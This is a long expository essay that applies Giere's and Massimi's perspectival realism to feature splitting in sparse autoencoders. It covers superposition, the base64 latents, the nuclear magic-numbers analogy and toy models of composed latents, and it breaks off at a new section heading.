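# Perspectival realism about neural network features and the splitting of features in wider dictionaries

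## Sparse dictionaries and the splitting of features

Perspectival realism about neural network features holds that when researchers divide a network's internal activity into parts, called features, the resulting list can describe real structure in the network, but only some of it and from a perspective the researchers chose. A road map and a geological map can likewise both be accurate about the same county. Ronald Giere and Michela Massimi developed the general position in the philosophy of science. Applied to neural networks, it responds to a difficulty with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for producing these lists. The researcher chooses the autoencoder's size, and a larger one produces a different list, often with several specific features in place of a single general one. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and they disagree about whether it shows that features depend on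 our interests, that the smaller lists are incomplete, or something else.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called its *activation*. In a layer of 512 neurons, the activation has one number per neuron, so one can picture it as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

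The natural first way to interpret an activation is to examine its neurons one at a time. This works well in some image-recognition networks, where certain neurons plainly detect curves, but it mostly works badly in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a one-layer language model and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called *polysemantic*. One member of the group then scored neurons for how well he could interpret them, on a scale up to 14, without knowing what he was scoring. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a guess.

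Most later work starts from the explanation Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave for this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They take a *feature*, roughly a property that the network represents, to be a direction in the activation space. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. If features are directions, an activation is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present.

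A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network that tolerates a little overlap between features can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, the features that overlap with it look slightly present too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

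Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The group noted that these results don't settle how much superposition there is in a large model.

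Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since the network has more features than neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network could store its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions were rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose four situations are equally likely and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in just one of them, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two of them, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. So training favours the polysemantic neuron. Whatever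 explains polysemanticity, nobody can infer the number of a network's features from its neurons.

### Features and latents

The word "feature" is confusingly ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use it for single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world which that represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

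Some definitions of a feature also settle in advance how far features depend on us. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so what counts as a feature depends partly on what people can interpret. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition but doubted it, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. They instead treated a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular.

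Here, a *feature* is a property that the network itself represents or uses. A *latent* is an entry in a dictionary that researchers have trained on the network's activations, and it may or may not capture a feature. Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for both, so their phrase "feature splitting" strictly refers to the splitting of latents. The dispute is over whether anything in the network corresponds to the split.

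### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of a bigger one out of a few directions from a long list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first turns an activation **x** into one number for each latent:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

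Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent is active, or *fires*, when its number is above zero. A decoder then adds the directions of the active latents back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that latent *i* contributes, and the list of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activations (8 billion, in this case):

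$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' numbers multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. Every $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller, with no gain in sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who developed the method for language models in parallel, give this explanation in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

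*Width*, written *m*, is the number of latents, which the researcher fixes before training. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. In the design above, the researcher controls L0 only indirectly, since a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some later designs fix the number of active latents directly. The researcher can choose width more freely, and Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. The number of features in the layer is a separate, unknown quantity that does not appear in the equations.

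The loss also has no term for whether the latents match anything the network uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering the underlying structure is a separate goal. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the activations are sums of unknown "ground truth network features" and hope that each one will have a close match in the dictionary. For a real language model, there is no known list of true features to check the dictionary against.

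There is indirect evidence that the latents capture something, though. In the same blind scoring, the median latent scored 12 and the median neuron 0. The latents are also not just copies of individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, 82% of latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. Bricken and colleagues also replaced the real activations in their small model with the rebuilt ones and ran the rest of the model on them. The 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79% of what the layer contributes to prediction, and a 131,072-latent one with a light sparsity penalty preserved 94.5%. The group concedes that these percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because 0% corresponds to a model with the whole layer removed.

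### The base64 case

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary computer data as text, using letters, digits and a couple of symbols. It is common in web pages and source code, so language models are trained on a lot of it. In the 512-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, a single base64 latent seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents, which together covered about the same tokens. The group noticed them because one that they had been studying failed to fire on some base64 strings, which looked like a bug.

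One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two raised the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer usually puts two adjacent digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is unlikely to be another digit. That is a real regularity in the model's input, and the model's predictions use it.

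The remaining latent followed no apparent rule at first. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. When the researchers decoded the strings that activated each latent most strongly, those for this latent contained stretches of ASCII, the standard code for plain characters. None of the top strings for the letter and digit latents did. So the model distinguishes base64 that encodes ordinary text from base64 that encodes other data, which the researchers had not been looking for. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had well over three specific to base64.

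Other latents behaved in the same way. The 512-latent dictionary had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of continuations like "denominator" and "remainder". A dictionary of 16,384 latents had, among others, one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier". A still wider dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of context. Latents from a narrow dictionary sometimes merge as well as split in a wider one, so the pattern isn't a strict tree.

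It would be hard to call either base64 list a fabrication. The dictionaries are trained only on the model's activations, not on what it does with them afterwards, yet the latents' effects on the next token fit the contexts in which they fire. When the group scrambled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result, they got many latents for single tokens and could make little sense of the others. Both lists seem to reflect something the model learned, though they give different counts of its base64 features.

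### What either list described

If the contents of a list of features change with a setting that the researcher chooses, it is unclear what the list describes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the features from an SAE are not a unique decomposition, so as mechanisms they are "underdetermined". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the kind of units that would avoid this problem. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that do not divide further. Splitting threatens uniqueness most directly, but it also bears on completeness and indivisibility.

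Philosophers of science have long argued about how to interpret such claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, a realist believes that the world a science investigates exists independently of our minds, that the science's claims about it are literally true or false, and that the best of them amount to knowledge. A realist about features would say that a network has or lacks a base64 feature regardless of what anyone thinks, and that research can find out which. Instrumentalists treat statements about unobservable things as tools for predicting and organising observations. An instrumentalist about features asks whether talk of a base64 feature helps to predict or steer the network, and sees no further question about whether the feature is really there.

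Networks are an odd subject for this argument because every weight and activation is open to inspection, so nothing is hidden in the way a proton is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the study of them as a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal. People dispute which grouping of the numbers, if any, is the network's own. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not choose, though finding similar latents in two separately trained models inclined them towards realism.

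There are two readings of splitting. On the *finite-set reading*, the network has a definite list of features, and dictionaries approximate it better or worse. Bricken and colleagues conjectured something similar, that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a narrow dictionary returns a blurred summary of each cluster. In the same paper they allow that, on some versions of the theory, the question of the correct number of features may have no good answer. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the newest defence of the finite-set reading in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, where they argue that wider dictionaries recover a growing share of one fixed list, the most common features first. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team is among those who doubt this reading, and asks in the essay *the strong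 feature hypothesis could be wrong* whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple concepts and what could decide it.

On the *interest-relative reading*, which list of features is right depends on the purpose of the person asking. Williams and colleagues take this view, and say that researchers treat splitting as a problem because they assume there is one true decomposition still to find. They argue that biology does without that assumption. One scientist studies organs, another cells, another molecules, and which level matters most depends on the research. Leask and colleagues give similar practical advice, to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task, but are unsure whether canonical units exist. The interest-relative reading will suit an instrumentalist, but it doesn't require instrumentalism. Organs and molecules are both real, and perspectival realism tries to show that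 features can also have real structure while allowing a choice of how to view it.

The philosophical argument comes first, because nothing can count against perspectival realism until it is clear what the view claims. Next is the mathematics of the training objective, which shows how much splitting to expect from the loss function alone. Experiments on synthetic data follow, where a dictionary can be marked right or wrong because the experimenter planted the features. Then come trained language models, with comparisons across widths, features that vary continuously, choices other than width, and latents that fail to activate on cases they ought to cover. Some of that evidence is from interventions, in which researchers alter a latent and watch the model's output. After these come the analogy with the scale of a map and statisticians' long experience with a very similar problem, how many clusters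 a data set contains. The last two questions are when a failed search shows that a feature is absent, and whether perspectival realism is distinct from instrumentalism and relativism.

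## What perspectival realism claims, and what it would claim about features

The American philosopher Ronald Giere put forward the modern version of the view in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), using colour as his model. In the chapter *Color Vision*, he calls colour vision the best exemplar of the perspectivism he finds in modern science. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether colours belong to objects or only to observers' experience. Giere argues that the world and the observer's visual system jointly produce colour experience. Human eyes respond to a limited band of wavelengths and other animals' eyes respond to different bands, so a bee and a person see the same flower differently. Neither is under an illusion, though each sees only part of what is there.

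Colour vision has something close to feature splitting. The human eye has three types of colour receptor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can excite all three types equally and look identical. An animal with a suitable fourth type of receptor could see them as two colours, much as the wider dictionary separated kinds of base64 that the narrow one lumped together. The distinction would be real, because the lights do differ, but it wouldn't make human colour judgements mistaken.

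Giere extends the argument first to instruments and then to theories, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains. Modern science observes mostly through instruments, and every instrument, like the eye, responds only to some stimuli. One telescope on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory registers only gamma rays in a particular energy range. A CAT scanner uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays to show its activity. Giere then argues that theories are selective in the same way. He takes a theory to be a set of models, which scientists build to represent some aspects of a thing and leave out others, as mapmakers do.

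A sparse autoencoder fits Giere's account of instruments quite well. It responds to directions that occur sparsely and help to rebuild the activations, and it misses much else. But a realist may not want Giere's conclusion that any claim to truth holds only within a perspective. He thinks scientists are entitled to say only that a model is similar to its target, in the respects and to the degree that matter for their purposes. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this is fully realism, since truth then seems to depend on what scientists are trying to do.

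### Realism about phenomena

The philosopher of science Michela Massimi keeps much of Giere's picture but changes the part about truth. In *Perspectivism*, she describes the position as an attempt at a middle ground between scientific realism and antirealism. Her book *Perspectival Realism* (2022) is the fullest statement of it. She asks how communities of scientists with different tools and assumptions come to have reliable knowledge, whereas realists have usually asked whether electrons exist or whether our best theories are approximately true. She is a realist about what these communities come to know, which she calls *phenomena*.

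A phenomenon in her sense is an event, such as the bending of cathode rays in a magnetic field. It has to be stable, meaning it rests on a *lawlike dependency*, a regular connection in nature such as the one between greenhouse gas emissions and global warming. It also has to be *modally robust*. Philosophers use "modal" for what could or would happen, as opposed to what does happen. A modally robust phenomenon would occur under many different experimental, theoretical and modelling conditions, and people can infer it from different kinds of data.

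For Massimi, a *perspective* is the whole working practice of a scientific community at a particular time, including its claims, the tools and theories that produced them, and its standards for judging whether those tools are reliable. She holds that a claim is true if it corresponds to how the world is, whatever perspective it came from, but that its justification depends on perspective. A seventeenth-century astronomer and a modern one can both be right that Jupiter has moons, though they would defend the claim with different instruments and standards of evidence. Other communities can check the claim by their own standards and keep it or drop it.

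Massimi calls scientific models *inferential blueprints*. A joiner can use an architect's blueprint to work out what to cut, although it is flat, leaves out most of the house and distorts some of the rest. A scientific model likewise lets people infer what may happen if the system is as the model describes. Massimi denies that an accurate model must match its target part by part. If she is right, a dictionary could teach us something true about a network even if its latents did not correspond one to one with items in the network.

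### Magic numbers

Her example from nuclear physics shows how these ideas fit together. Nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Physicists call these numbers *magic*, and a university text's chapter on the *Shell model* lists them as 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, so the course notes *Nuclear Models* call it "doubly magic".

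Some of the evidence came from people who were not studying nuclei. Ritchie's (2023) review, *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, describes how early twentieth-century meteorologists sent up balloons and found that the proportions of the gases in the lower atmosphere did not change with altitude. Scientists who studied rocks and meteorites found that nuclei with particular neutron numbers were abundant in both. Together these results pointed to a single pattern of abundance across very different places, which a theory of the nucleus had to explain.

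The early liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid. It accounts for fission and the overall energy that binds a nucleus, but it can't explain the magic numbers. The shell model places protons and neutrons in energy levels, as chemists do with electrons in an atom, and each level holds a limited number of particles. A nucleus is especially stable when its particles exactly fill the levels below a large gap.

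A simple version of the shell model, in which a spring-like force holds each particle, gets only the first three numbers right. Its successive shells hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 protons (or neutrons), so the gaps come at 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer, and independently a German group that included Hans Jensen, added a strong *spin-orbit interaction*, which makes a particle's energy depend on whether its spin lines up with its orbital motion. The interaction pulls one large level down from each of the higher shells. These levels hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 particles, and the gaps move accordingly:

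$$20+8=28,\qquad 40+10=50,\qquad 70+12=82,\qquad 112+14=126$$

The shell model's claims agree with abundance data that other communities had collected for other reasons, and later models of the nucleus kept the spin-orbit interaction. For Massimi, this checking between perspectives turns "the nucleus might be like this" into knowledge. Scientists know how a nucleus's stability depends on its numbers of protons and neutrons, which supports claims about what would happen, such as that a nucleus with 82 protons would be unusually stable. This knowledge doesn't require believing that the shell model is a complete picture of the nucleus. This matters because physicists use more than two dozen nuclear models, many of which contradict each other. The philosopher Margaret Morrison takes these contradictions to show that perspectivism is just instrumentalism under another name.

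A newer result makes the example more interesting for dictionaries. The American Physical Society's *Exposing Nuclear Magic* (2026) describes how Ding and collaborators calculated the energy levels in nuclei at different resolutions. At high resolution, the levels had only modest gaps, at proton numbers 34 and 58, which are not magic numbers. As the group lowered the resolution, those gaps disappeared and others opened at the familiar magic numbers, until the levels looked much like the shell model's. So the gaps depend on a resolution that the physicist chooses, while the measured stability of lead-208 does not.

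The shell model's gaps match which nuclei are stable, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as artefacts just because a more detailed description exists. By the same reasoning, a wider dictionary isn't automatically more accurate about a network than a narrow one. But the physicists can calculate step by step from one resolution to another, and they have measurements that show which gaps matter. Researchers usually train dictionaries of different widths separately, and they have no comparable measurement.

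### Doubts about robustness

Ritchie admires the book but is puzzled by its account of phenomena. Massimi already accepts lawlike dependencies that hold regardless of anyone's perspective, and these determine much of what would happen under different conditions. Ritchie thinks it would be more natural to say that scientists discover aspects of these dependencies, and to count robustness as part of the world too, but Massimi makes robustness depend partly on the scientific communities that do the inferring.

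In the book, Massimi answers by treating modal robustness as a *secondary quality*, the traditional name for a property, such as colour, that a thing has in relation to observers. Robustness arises from a stable event, the data that bear on it, and a community able to infer the event from the data. The event would be the same if no scientist had ever studied it, and only its status as a phenomenon depends on us.

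This keeps the world independent of scientists but leaves a practical difficulty. Massimi takes lawlikeness to be primitive, meaning that she doesn't define it in terms of anything more basic. Scientists therefore have to find out which events are stable by seeing which ones they can still infer from several perspectives, and they have no separate test of whether they are right. That seems acceptable in a theory of how people come to know things, but someone who applies the theory should list the checks in advance. Otherwise, a defender can blame every failed check on a bad perspective.

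Potochnik raises another doubt in *Perspectival Realism. By Michela Massimi*. She notes that Massimi defines a perspective very broadly, including a community's standards of evidence as well as its tools, and wonders whether communities that differ so much often compare results. Perhaps the communities in the book's cases already share much of their perspective, in which case it isn't clear that their differences produce the knowledge.

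Even sympathetic readers disagree about how realist Massimi's view is. Kendig (2023), in *Finding realism in a plurality of situated scientific perspectives*, reads Massimi as saying that human points of view partly make the real world, which is hard to reconcile with stable events that would be the same without us. Kendig also questions Massimi's account of natural kinds such as water or the electron. Massimi defines a kind as an open-ended grouping of phenomena that scientists have built up over time, and says the grouping "could not have been that different". Kendig, however, expects that communities with very different values and assumptions would have grouped things very differently.

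### What would be robust in a network

No philosopher or interpretability researcher appears to have applied Giere's or Massimi's view to neural network features by name. Williams and colleagues come closest. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across each other and serve different aims. They cite Sandra Mitchell for this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her among the perspectivists. Mitchell thinks each model gives accurate but partial knowledge, and that scientists can integrate the models. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They don't say which phenomena in a network would be robust, and Massimi doesn't discuss networks, so any candidates are a reconstruction of what she would have to claim.

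She defines a phenomenon as an event, so "the base64 feature" cannot be one. An event would be something like the model shifting its predictions in a particular way when it reads base64 text. A feature would be closer to one of her natural kinds, a grouping of such events. Ritchie uses heavy water to illustrate how flexible these groupings can be. It has the atomic structure of water, with a heavier form of hydrogen, but it is poisonous and boils at a higher temperature. Whether to call it water may depend on whether one is interested in atomic structure or in what organisms can drink, but its properties are the same either way. Similarly, someone who wants to remove encoded strings from a text could count base64 letters and base64 digits as one feature, while someone who wants to explain why the model seldom predicts another digit after a single digit would need two.

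Her definition of a perspective is so broad that changing a dictionary's width doesn't produce a new one. The researchers, the training objective, the activations and the standards of evidence all stay the same. Width is part of the *vantage point*, the set of choices that fixes what a dictionary can show. Agreement between dictionaries of different widths is therefore much weaker evidence than the agreement between the meteorologists and the people who studied meteorites. The two dictionaries may agree because the same loss function shaped both, so Potochnik's question about partly shared perspectives applies here. A harder check would use a method that has little in common with sparse autoencoders, such as training a classifier on human-labelled examples or recording the model's outputs without looking inside it.

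The simplest candidate for the phenomenon is a single latent. It would count as robust only if a latent with nearly the same direction, firing on nearly the same tokens, reappeared when researchers changed the random starting point, the width, the sparsity penalty and the training data. The narrow dictionary's base64 latent fails this test because it split into three in a wider dictionary. A latent is also part of the dictionary by definition, so treating it as the phenomenon is a bit like confusing a thermometer's reading with the temperature. A latent that keeps reappearing is at most good evidence of something in the network that produces it.

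A group of related latents has a better chance. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a latent as a set, roughly the set of inputs on which it fires, and defines splitting in those terms. A broad latent θ splits into specific latents θ₁ to θᵣ when

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j \quad\text{with}\quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

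The specific latents together cover about the same inputs as the broad one, and they hardly overlap. Their total coverage has to stay about the same when the dictionary's width changes. The base64 latents do well on this test, since the three specific latents covered about the same tokens as the broad one.

Deciding which latents belong to the group is difficult. In a dictionary with many thousands of latents, a researcher who already knows which tokens to cover can probably assemble some group that covers them, so the rule for grouping has to be chosen before the comparison. The obvious rule is to look for what the same paper calls a *feature family*, several latents that tend to fire together. A researcher who used this rule would miss the split, because latents that result from a split almost never fire together.

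The third candidate is a subspace, a flat region of the activation space with more than one dimension, such as a plane. Suppose the network represents some quantity as a position in a plane. A single latent can only reconstruct points along one line out from the origin, so a dictionary that may use only one latent at a time needs many of them to cover the plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a dictionary must split a feature that needs several dimensions if it may activate fewer latents than that at once and the reconstruction has to be accurate. In that case the latents could change completely from one dictionary to the next while the plane stayed the same. To count as robust, the plane would have to be covered by the latents of different dictionaries and found by other methods too. It would also have to be small, because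 any collection of latents lies in some subspace, and finding the same subspace again means very little if it is most of the activation space.

The last candidate is a causal effect on the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* observes that the things researchers call features are all internal units on which one can intervene. A causal effect fits Massimi's definitions better than the other candidates do. It is an event, and it supports claims about what would happen, such as the claim that suppressing a certain direction would make base64 characters less likely as the next token. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the activation and running the model again. The claim would have to still hold if they chose the direction differently, or intervened with a different strength or on different texts.

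An effect on the output is the candidate most likely to persist across dictionaries, but it tells us the least about the network's internals. Networks with quite different internal representations could respond to base64 in the same way, so a robust effect is compatible with many lists of features, including lists that a finite-set theorist and an instrumentalist would each accept. Single latents would tell us a great deal about the network's own parts, but they are the least likely to persist. The perspectival realist therefore has to name the candidate before claiming that something persists, and experiments have to show which candidates do.

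### Partial, dependent on settings, dependent on purposes

People who discuss splitting often conflate three claims. *Partiality* is the claim that a dictionary captures only some of the structure in a network's activations. *Dependence on settings* is the claim that which structure it captures depends on its width, its sparsity and other choices made in building it. *Dependence on purposes* is the interest-relative reading, applied to the choice of a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries illustrate the first two claims. Dependence on purposes is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from the other two.

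Elhage and colleagues trained a network that stored exactly five features, arranged as a pentagon. A dictionary with three latents trained on this network would be partial, because it couldn't have a latent for each feature. A dictionary with five or twenty latents would probably give a different list of features, so the list depends on the dictionary's settings. But the right answer would still be five features, whether the researcher wanted to steer the network or just describe it.

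The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty makes a similar point about scientific instruments. He argues that Giere is right that every detector has limits, but that an ordinary realist can accept this. A telescope may register only gamma rays, but that doesn't suggest that a star emits nothing else, and scientists combine instruments because each one leaves things out. Similarly, someone who holds the finite-set reading can agree that every dictionary is partial and recommend training more of them.

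To conclude that the choice of list depends on our purposes, one needs the further premise that nothing in the network itself favours one list over the others. The fact that each list is partial doesn't support that premise. Purposes can decide even between complete descriptions. For example, one can give a point's position on a plane as distances east and north, or as a direction and a distance from the origin. Both descriptions are complete, and which is better depends on whether one is laying out city blocks or aiming a radar. The disagreement is over whether features are like these coordinates or like the five in the toy network.

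Some of the confusion arises because the "right" dictionary can mean the useful one or the correct one. Everyone, including realists, agrees that which dictionary is most useful depends on the task, just as a doctor who wants to see brain activity orders a PET scan. Leask and colleagues' advice to try several widths can be read as making only this point. The controversial claim is that once we have said which dictionary is useful for what, there is no further question about which is correct.

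Giere comes close to the controversial claim, because he lets purposes settle how similar a model has to be to its target. Massimi doesn't go so far. She rejects an ideal atlas or privileged catalogue of the world's basic units, which seems to rule out canonical features, but she thinks lawlike dependencies that don't change with our interests limit how anyone can group things. Potochnik suggests going further than Massimi, since different fields may keep incompatible, partly overlapping groupings indefinitely, each suited to its own purposes. She cites research on aggression, where behavioural geneticists and neuroscientists define the subject differently and show no sign of settling on one definition. One could accept this and still be a realist about modally robust phenomena, giving up only the assumption that they fall into a single set of kinds. For a network, that would mean that there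 are facts about what happens when someone changes an activation, but no fact about how many features the network has.

Splitting alone can't establish perspectival realism about features, because the finite-set reading also predicts splitting. Better evidence would be two lists of features that pass the same checks, where each correctly predicts the results of some interventions that the other gets wrong, and no single list gets all of those interventions right. If researchers found a list that did, the finite-set reading would look much stronger.

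## What the training objective rewards as a dictionary grows

The finite-set reading predicts splitting, but people who hold it disagree about whether a narrow or a wide dictionary comes closer to the network's own list of features. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that narrow dictionaries blur finer true features (the *blurring hypothesis*). If they are right, the network has separate features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. They suggest that such features point in nearly the same direction because they have nearly the same effect on the next token.

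The *composition hypothesis* is that the true features are simpler than the split latents. On this view, the network has one feature for the word "the" and others for physics and mathematics, and the sparsity penalty fuses them into composed latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits Till (2024) with the argument that a dictionary with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of individual features. Composed latents that share the "the" feature would also point in similar directions, so the clusters of similar latents that Bricken and colleagues found fit both hypotheses.

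Many people who hold either hypothesis also accept a more ambitious claim, which critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that everything a network computes passes through features stored as directions, and that each feature stands for a concept a person could understand in isolation. If so, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network, and someone could search it for dangerous behaviour. This goes beyond the finite-set reading, because a network could have a definite list of features that make no sense to us. Bricken and colleagues don't commit to the strong claim. They are unsure whether there is a correct number of features, partly because a network might represent some things as feature manifolds, continuous families that no finite set of directions describes uniquely. They wonder whether manifolds explain why features kept splitting.

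The loss function also produces splitting, though, and it does so in cases where we know what the network's features are.

### Coloured shapes

Suppose a network represents shapes that come in three colours and three forms. It gives each of these six properties a direction of length one, and the six directions are at right angles to one another. The activation for a blue square is the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction. The network has six features by stipulation.

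A dictionary with six latents can match them exactly. On a blue square, two latents fire at strength 1, and the sparsity term is 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with nine latents can instead give one latent to each combination. The blue-square latent points along the sum of the two directions, which has length

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$$

so this one latent rebuilds the activation perfectly by firing at strength 1.41. An ordinary encoder can do this. It adds the "blue" and "square" components and subtracts 1, which leaves a positive number for blue squares and zero or less for everything else, so the latent fires only on blue squares. The composed dictionary therefore has the lower loss at every penalty weak enough for its latents to fire at all, even though it is the wrong list.

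Combining properties in one latent reduces the penalty even when their vectors aren't at right angles. The sum of two vectors is shorter than their lengths added together unless they point the same way, so one latent along the sum has a smaller penalty than two along the parts. The reduction grows with the number of properties. If the shapes also come in three sizes, the atomic dictionary needs nine latents and has a penalty of 3, and the composed one needs 27 and has a penalty of √3, about 1.73. A shortage of latents limits composition. A six-latent dictionary that used only combinations would have none for three of the nine coloured shapes, and with a weak penalty the reconstruction error would outweigh the reduction. So a researcher who widened the dictionary from six latents to nine would see "blue" split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", though the network had not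 changed.

Bricken and colleagues call a code *local* if each combination has its own feature and *compositional* if the parts have separate features. They concede that their sparsity penalty may push the dictionary too far towards local codes, which are sparser. But they think the network does use local codes to some extent. In their one-layer model, each feature adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of each possible next token. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, each would raise the score for "Lagrangian", but the two together would add nothing extra. A feature for the combination could supply the extra, making the model's predictions sharper.

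This is a good reason to expect some local codes in that model. It is weaker for deeper networks, where later layers can combine "the" with physics before the network makes its prediction. It also depends on the combination affecting what the network should output. In the network with the coloured shapes, a blue-square feature would be useful only if blue squares called for some output that blue things and squares in general did not.

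### A thousand latents for two clusters

Composed latents stand for combinations that occur, but the loss can also favour latents that stand for nothing. An appendix to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) shows this with artificial data. The data are points in 100 dimensions scattered around two centres, **μ** and −**μ**, each at distance 2 from the origin, by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One can tell which centre a point belongs to more than 95% of the time, so the natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre.

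An autoencoder with only two latents reliably found roughly this solution when the penalty λ was between 1 and 3. With a weaker penalty, both latents often fired on almost every point, and with a stronger one, often neither fired.

The researchers wanted to show that a wide autoencoder could reach a lower loss than the two-latent solution however much data it had. Training one can't show this because the result depends on the sample, so they constructed a dictionary without training. They drew 1,000 random points from the same distribution and used them, scaled down, as the encoder's weights. They scaled the same vectors to length one for the decoder's directions and gave every latent the same threshold. For each penalty, they tuned only the scale. This random dictionary had a lower loss than the best two-latent one over a wide range of penalties. They stopped the comparison at about λ =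 7, beyond which the two-latent dictionary fired on fewer than 2% of the points. Wide autoencoders trained on the data also learned solutions with many active latents.

The noise explains most of this. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 4 comes from the centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents on the line through the centres can account for at most 5 of the 104. A thousand latents can also account for some of the other 99, which is all noise. Anyone who compared the two dictionaries only on reconstruction and sparsity would pick the larger one, which mostly describes noise.

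Activations in a language model surely don't form round clouds, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a real layer resembles one. But the worry extends beyond artificial data. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Parents and children

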